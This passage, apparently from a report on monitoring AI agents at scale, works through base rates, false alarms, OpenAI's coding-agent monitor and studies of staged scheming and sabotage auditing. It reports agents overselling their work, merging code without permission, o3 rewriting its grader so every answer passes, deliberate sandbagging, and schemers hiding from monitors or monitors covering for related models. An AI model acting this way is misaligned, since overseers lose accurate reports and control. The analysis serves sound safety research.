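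Half an hour is also very little time to check an agent's work. Wijk and colleagues found that transcripts were often many millions of tokens long and that short extracts were difficult to interpret without a lot of context. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Staff will have to rely on the passages that the monitor selects or ask another AI model for help, and some false alarms will still be unresolved after half an hour.

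The false positive rate therefore determines how often OpenAI has to stop harmless work. Suppose the monitor reads a million harmless runs a month, each false page takes half an hour to check, and staff fail to clear one in five in time. These figures are invented, since OpenAI has published none.

| False positive rate for severe alerts | False pages a day | Hours of checking a day | Mistaken pauses |
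|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 17 | 7 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1.7 | 2 every three days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 every 15 days |

The rule causes almost no disruption at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 1,000 someone has to spend most of the day and night checking false alarms, and research stops several times a day.

Large tests are especially vulnerable to mistaken pauses if a single page can pause the whole test. If errors are independent, a test with 20,000 harmless agents and a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has an 86% chance of at least one false page and about a one in three chance of a mistaken pause.

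Some mistaken pauses are worth accepting, because staff can restart a paused test but cannot undo a break-in at another company. But if there are too many, researchers will press for a higher threshold, and tired staff may become less strict about what "conclusively" means. OpenAI would have to repeat its replay with any higher threshold, because a monitor that pages staff less often might not have paged them about the first messages on 8 July.

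## Monitoring AI agents for scheming and sabotage at scale

A large AI company may have thousands of cases a month in which an agent exaggerates how well its work went, but only a few or none in which an agent secretly sabotages its developer's research. Most of a monitor's alarms about exaggeration can therefore be correct while almost all of its alarms about sabotage are false, even if its error rates are the same for both.

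### One monitor at two base rates

Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a month. Its monitor catches 90% of the behavior it is set up to detect and has a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Sabotage in one session per million | Misconduct in 2% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10 | 200,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 9 | 180,000 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 95% |

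In both columns, an alarm multiplies the odds by 900. Nearly every misconduct alarm is therefore real. For sabotage, an alarm raises the odds from 1:1,000,000 to about 1:1,100.

The two columns also call for different responses. If each review takes an hour, about 60 people working full time could check the 10,000 sabotage alarms. At $50 a review, each catch would cost roughly $56,000, which could be worth paying if the sabotage would otherwise have spoiled a safety test of a new model. Nobody would review 190,000 misconduct alarms one by one, so the company would do better to treat them as statistics and change how it trains the model.

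When a monitor raises the same alarm for both, the nine sabotage cases are mixed in with some 190,000 alarms, or about one in 21,000, yet the company can truthfully report a precision of 95%. A monitor needs a separate alarm for sabotage, or at least a severity score that ranks the worst cases first.

Most sabotage alarms would be real only if the false positive rate fell below about one in a million. By the rule of three, a company needs three million harmless sessions without a false alarm to demonstrate such a rate. Few organisations could collect that many harmless sessions, but this company has them in about nine days.

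### Misconduct in real coding sessions

The 2% in the example is close to what one group has measured. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 coding sessions. Zhang did the work for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

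One kind was overselling, where an agent makes its work sound more finished or certain than it is. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not get to work. The other was monitor evasion, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for instance by merging code into a program's main version without authorisation. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria. The table counts only severe cases, meaning those that were blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences.

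| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

When a detector reports a rate as low as 1.9%, false alarms could account for most of it. The second collection provides a check, because the judge flagged at most one of its 3,671 sessions for monitor evasion (a rate that rounds to 0.0%). The judge's false positive rate on that traffic was therefore almost certainly below 0.13%. If harmless SWE-chat sessions are similar, no more than about seven of the roughly 95 sessions flagged there were false alarms. They may not be similar, since the users and projects were different.

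A precision figure published for one collection may not hold for another, because their rates of monitor evasion differ. The monitor in the example would have a precision of about 95% at the SWE-chat rate, but only about 20% at a rate of one case in 3,671 sessions.

The base rate also changes as developers release new models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Suppose misconduct falls from 2% of sessions to 0.2%. The monitor still raises about 10,000 false alarms a month, but its real alarms drop from 180,000 to 18,000, so its precision falls from 95% to 64%. Staff might blame the monitor for a drop in precision that was caused by better-behaved agents.

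None of these rates is a rate of scheming, which could be thousands of times rarer.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. According to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read an agent's actions and reasoning after each session, and passed suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that in the monitor's first five months, it read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system.

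The monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for a small team to examine properly. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, it raised a moderate alert in at most one session in 20,000. The false positive rate for moderate alerts must be lower still, since some of the alerts were real.

The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret, because what it rules out depends on the detection rate. With no alerts in n sessions, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/n on the rate of sessions that would raise one. If the monitor catches a share d of scheming sessions, the limit on scheming itself is:

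b < 3 / (n × d)

With 20 million sessions and a perfect monitor, scheming occurs in fewer than one session in 6.7 million. If the monitor catches 10% of scheming sessions, the upper limit is one in 670,000. If it catches 1%, the limit is one in 67,000, which would allow for 300 scheming sessions in those five months.

OpenAI had some evidence about the monitor's detection rate. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. This is a better test than counting how many of the monitor's alarms were real, because employees found these cases without it. The number of reports matters, since catching ten out of ten would support a detection rate above 74%, but three out of three only above 37%.

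A monitor can flag every case of misconduct that employees report and still miss many others, because employees tend to report what is easy to see, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. Suppose half of all misconduct is obvious, and the monitor catches all of it while employees notice a tenth. The other half is subtle, and the monitor catches 20% of it while employees notice none. The monitor will have flagged every case that employees reported, but only 60% of misconduct overall. If scheming means hiding from people, employee reports are especially weak evidence about how much of it a monitor misses.

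### A monitor in several layers

By October 2026 OpenAI had a more elaborate system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent and an automated investigation) followed by a human response.

The cost of careful reading is a good reason to use layers. Hall and Thompson (2026) note in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, or about $300 each. At that price, reading ten million sessions a month would cost $3 billion, while investigating 10,000 alarms would cost $3 million. Those transcripts were unusually long, so ordinary sessions should be cheaper, but reading them all would still cost 1,000 times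 as much as investigating the alarms.

Each layer can also miss real sabotage. If each of the four automated layers flags 95% of sabotage, and their misses are independent, 81% reaches human reviewers.

OpenAI lists several ways to test the system: running it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. Tests on recorded incidents have all the weaknesses of a replay test. Audits of current traffic can correct for some of these weaknesses if they include randomly chosen sessions that raised no alarm.

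Random audits of unflagged sessions are a practical way to measure missed misconduct, but for rare sabotage a company has to rely on staged cases. In the misconduct column of the first table, the monitor misses 20,000 sessions a month, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. In the sabotage column, the monitor misses one session, and a sample of the same size has about a one in 10,000 chance of including it.

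### Tests on staged scheming

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest tests of this kind. The monitors were given an agent's actions but not its reasoning, and scored each session from 1 to 10 for how suspicious it looked. The researchers chose the monitors' instructions using 2,000 sessions invented by language models. They then tested the monitors on a more realistic set of 7,500 sessions, in which agents ran real code in closed environments. In half of these, the agent had received and completed a secret harmful task, such as adding a hidden way into a computer system.

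The best monitors had a partial area under the ROC curve of 0.85 to 0.87. This measure is the average detection rate over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, so random guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The result shows that developers can build a useful monitor without waiting for real examples of scheming.

The score of 0.87 does not show how the monitor would do in the first table. A monitor that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1%, and 91% of scheming at every rate above that, would also score about 0.87. At a 1% false positive rate, ten million sessions produce 100,000 false alarms. The test had about 3,750 harmless sessions, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would have meant about four false alarms, too few to measure the rate accurately.

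Storf and colleagues also tried to improve their monitor by repeatedly rewriting its instructions to deal with the sessions it had misjudged. After three rounds, further corrections did more harm than good because fixing one kind of mistake introduced others. Automated rewriting usually did no better than picking the best of 15 candidate versions, and sometimes made the monitor worse on the realistic sessions. A company that adds a sentence to its monitor's instructions after every incident should expect the same problem, and replaying only the latest incident would not reveal it.

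Choosing clear cases may also have affected the scores. The test excludes about 49% of the sessions with a secret task because the agent did not complete the task. This made the labels reliable, but a deployed monitor would also have to judge failed attempts.

### AI auditors for cheating and hidden abilities

Hall and Thompson tested AI models as auditors of sessions from METR that people had already labelled. Some sessions contained reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Others contained sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does badly to hide its abilities.

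With a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would accept them all. Every auditor identified this as cheating. Such plain evidence is common when agents cheat without trying to hide it from people. The testers staged most of the sandbagging by telling a model to do badly and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

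A 5% false positive rate would produce about 500,000 false alarms in ten million sessions. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes the result as 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With a 98% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, that ratio corresponds to a base rate of about 3%. Precision would be lower for rarer misbehavior.

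Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second part may seem odd, since most of the alarms are false. It works because false alarms can be subtracted. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the auditor flags a share b × d + (1 − b) × f of all sessions, so:

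b = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose an auditor with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.5% of sessions. The base rate is then (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 2%, but the calculation doesn't identify which flagged sessions are true positives.

The estimate is only as accurate as the false positive rate used to calculate it. If the true false positive rate is 5.1%, the base rate is about 1.9% instead of 2%, a difference of 1,300 sessions per million. That error hardly matters when the base rate is near 2%, but it makes the estimate useless if the company is trying to find out whether sabotage occurs in one session per million or in none.

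Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, but both models refused to label the sessions. The researchers suspect that different instructions would have solved this. Anyone who uses a model as a monitor should count its refusals separately, since a session it declined to read looks just like one it found harmless.

### Sabotage that looks like a mistake

Someone or something has to decide whether the alarms from all these monitors are real. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can do this when the saboteur is skilled. A human researcher playing a misaligned AI carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions meant to reach a different conclusion. Twenty-five auditors made 104 checks. For each check, they had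 90 minutes, the full records of the work and help from AI models, and they could run their own experiments.

The human auditors' area under the ROC curve was 0.59, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. At one threshold they flagged 51% of the sabotaged work and 31% of the honest work. For 16 of the 33 separate flaws the saboteur had introduced, no auditor identified even part of the flaw. Among the AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra had an area of 0.74 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.73, although neither could run experiments. These two probably did better than the people, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

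In this test, half the projects were sabotaged, and the auditors knew that. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the projects that auditors judged more likely than not to be sabotaged would actually be sabotaged. Picking projects at random would find sabotage 1% of the time, so the auditors' judgments would add little information.

Suppose auditors like these reviewed the alarms in the ten-million-session example, nine of them real sabotage and 10,000 false. They would dismiss about half of the real ones and keep about 3,100 of the false ones. There would still be about 700 false alarms for each real one, down from about 1,100.

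The result probably doesn't apply to all sabotage. If an agent deletes a backup or copies a password, the computer records it, and the reviewer only has to find out whether the agent had permission. A badly designed experiment, by contrast, could be an honest mistake, which is common in research. The saboteur in the study also had the advantage of already knowing what the honest experiment had found. One person produced all the sabotage, so the figures may reflect that researcher's skill as much as sabotage in general.

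### Copies of one model

Most of a company's ten million sessions may be run by copies of a single model, which have the same training and therefore much the same dispositions. If one copy commits sabotage, the others might well do the same in a similar situation, just as hundreds of agents joined the same attack in July. The calculations so far have left this out by treating each session as a separate potential attacker. Network security makes the same assumption, since catching one intruder there does little to stop another.

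A confirmed catch is therefore useful well beyond the session it came from. The company can withdraw the model, search all its stored sessions for the same behaviour, and look again at alarms that staff had dismissed. OpenAI has shown that a company may be willing to withdraw a model. *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI staff on an unreleased model that caused problems in internal use. The company took it down for further testing, although staff liked it and losing it slowed their work.

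What matters for this purpose is the chance of confirming at least one case, which can be high even when the chance for each session is low. Suppose that staff can examine only 500 of the 10,000 sabotage alarms each month, and choose them at random. Each of the ten sabotage sessions has a 90% chance of raising an alarm and then a 5% chance of a review, or 4.5% in all. If reviewers recognise sabotage when they see it, the chance that they find at least one case is:

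1 − (1 − 0.045)^10 = 37%

After five months it is 90%. The base-rate problem remains, since reviewers still read more than a thousand false alarms for each real one, but they don't have to reach every real case. Ranking the alarms by score would help them further.

An experiment by Anthropic shows that judging a model as a whole is promising but difficult. The company tested whether its checks on new models would expose three saboteur models. Its automated auditor found only one. The evidence that exposed the other two came from a person who read some of the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. The scores were useful for finding relevant transcripts, even where the automated auditor did not draw the right conclusion from them.

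Shared dispositions can also make sabotage harder to catch. The 90% figure depends on the assumption that each session is an independent chance to catch the model. If all the copies hide their sabotage in the same way, and the monitor can't recognise it, monitoring a thousand sessions is no more likely to catch it than monitoring one. The limits on scheming inferred from OpenAI's five months without a top-level alert depend on the same assumption.

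The monitor may be a copy or close relative of the model it is watching. If that model is inclined to scheme, the monitor may be inclined to cover for it. Even without that motive, one model may accept another's account too readily. Hall and Thompson quote a warning from METR's investigators that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. Using models from different developers as monitors should reduce both risks, although their errors may still be correlated, as with two stages of review.

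A catch is also weaker evidence about the other copies if something unusual in the session caused the behavior. For example, an agent may have obeyed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The company should fix that weakness and look for other sessions with the same page, but it has little reason to think the model has harmful goals.

### Agents that try not to look unusual

A scheming model is by definition trying to hide, and it may know a great deal about monitoring. It could behave normally whenever it expected to be caught. Detection rates measured on agents that cheat carelessly, or that follow a tester's secret instruction, may therefore greatly overstate how often monitors would catch such a model. Storf and colleagues acknowledge that real scheming may differ from the behaviour in their test. Some of their agents gave themselves away in code comments, which a careful schemer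 would leave out.

Shenoy and colleagues found some direct evidence that being able to choose targets helps a saboteur. Auditors identified fewer of the flaws when the saboteur could choose which experiments to attack than when it had to attack all of them. Shenoy and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and 12 sabotaged experiments could hardly support a stronger claim.

The monitor in the example might catch 90% of careless sabotage but only 10% of careful sabotage. If all ten cases a month were careful, it would find one instead of nine, with as many false alarms as before. The company couldn't tell from its records which kind of sabotage it was dealing with. Recent models are also harder to monitor than earlier ones, according to AISI.

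Monitoring can deter misconduct as well as detect it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from the economics of law enforcement, in which a penalty deters misconduct if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from misconduct

If a company audits one session in 1,000 and an audit always finds misconduct, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times the gain to deter misconduct. People usually can't pay a penalty that large. But a developer writes a model's training objective and can make the penalty in it as large as it likes. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can then deter every type of agent, if evidence survives attempts to conceal it and agents cannot learn in advance which sessions will be audited. If agents can erase the evidence, the developer has to make misconduct less rewarding or harder to hide, for example by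 giving an agent credit for stopping.

In their model, stronger auditing also means that any misconduct it fails to deter is better hidden. Suppose a company measures its monitor's detection rate, tells its agents about the monitor, and then counts fewer alarms. The agents may be committing less misconduct, or they may be committing just as much without being detected.

Whether penalties work this way on real models is disputed. Storf and colleagues argue that training a model not to scheme may remove the behaviour or may only teach the model to conceal it, and that developers cannot reliably tell which has happened. If they are right, alarms are more valuable as evidence about the model than as a training signal. A company that trains its model on every alarm until the alarms stop can no longer use them to test the model, much as a security team can no longer test a detector with a replay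 after adjusting the detector to pass it.

### Claims that outsiders could test

Companies could make their monitoring claims narrow enough for outside evaluators to test, and some of those claims would be fairly easy to check.

Coverage is probably the easiest to measure. An evaluator could start 3,000 harmless test sessions across the company's systems and check whether each one appears in the monitor's records. If none is missing, the monitor covers more than 99.9% of the places sampled. The evaluator should sample from a full list of systems that run agents and deliberately include the unusual ones. A random sample of ordinary coding sessions would have given OpenAI an excellent score in June 2026 and missed the research tests where its reasoning monitors were not running.

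Evaluators can also test the false positive rate if the company lets them see ordinary sessions, which may contain private or secret material. To support a rate below one in 20,000, they would need about 60,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

A claim such as "no session reached the highest severity level" should be backed by a test of how the monitor assigns severity. Evaluators could write sessions that independent experts agree belong at the highest level, mix them with ordinary ones and check how the monitor rates them. If it rates half of the severe sessions as moderate, reviewers should re-examine the 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's first five months of monitoring. As with any staged attack, the people who write the sessions should not have seen the monitor's instructions.

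Evaluators cannot confirm that a company's agents are not scheming. The evidence can support at most a conditional limit, such as fewer than one scheming session in 670,000 if the monitor catches at least 10% of such sessions. Evaluators can calculate the one-in-670,000 figure from the company's records, but they can test the 10% catch rate only against schemers they have thought of themselves. A published limit should therefore always come with a description of the staged cases used to test the catch rate.
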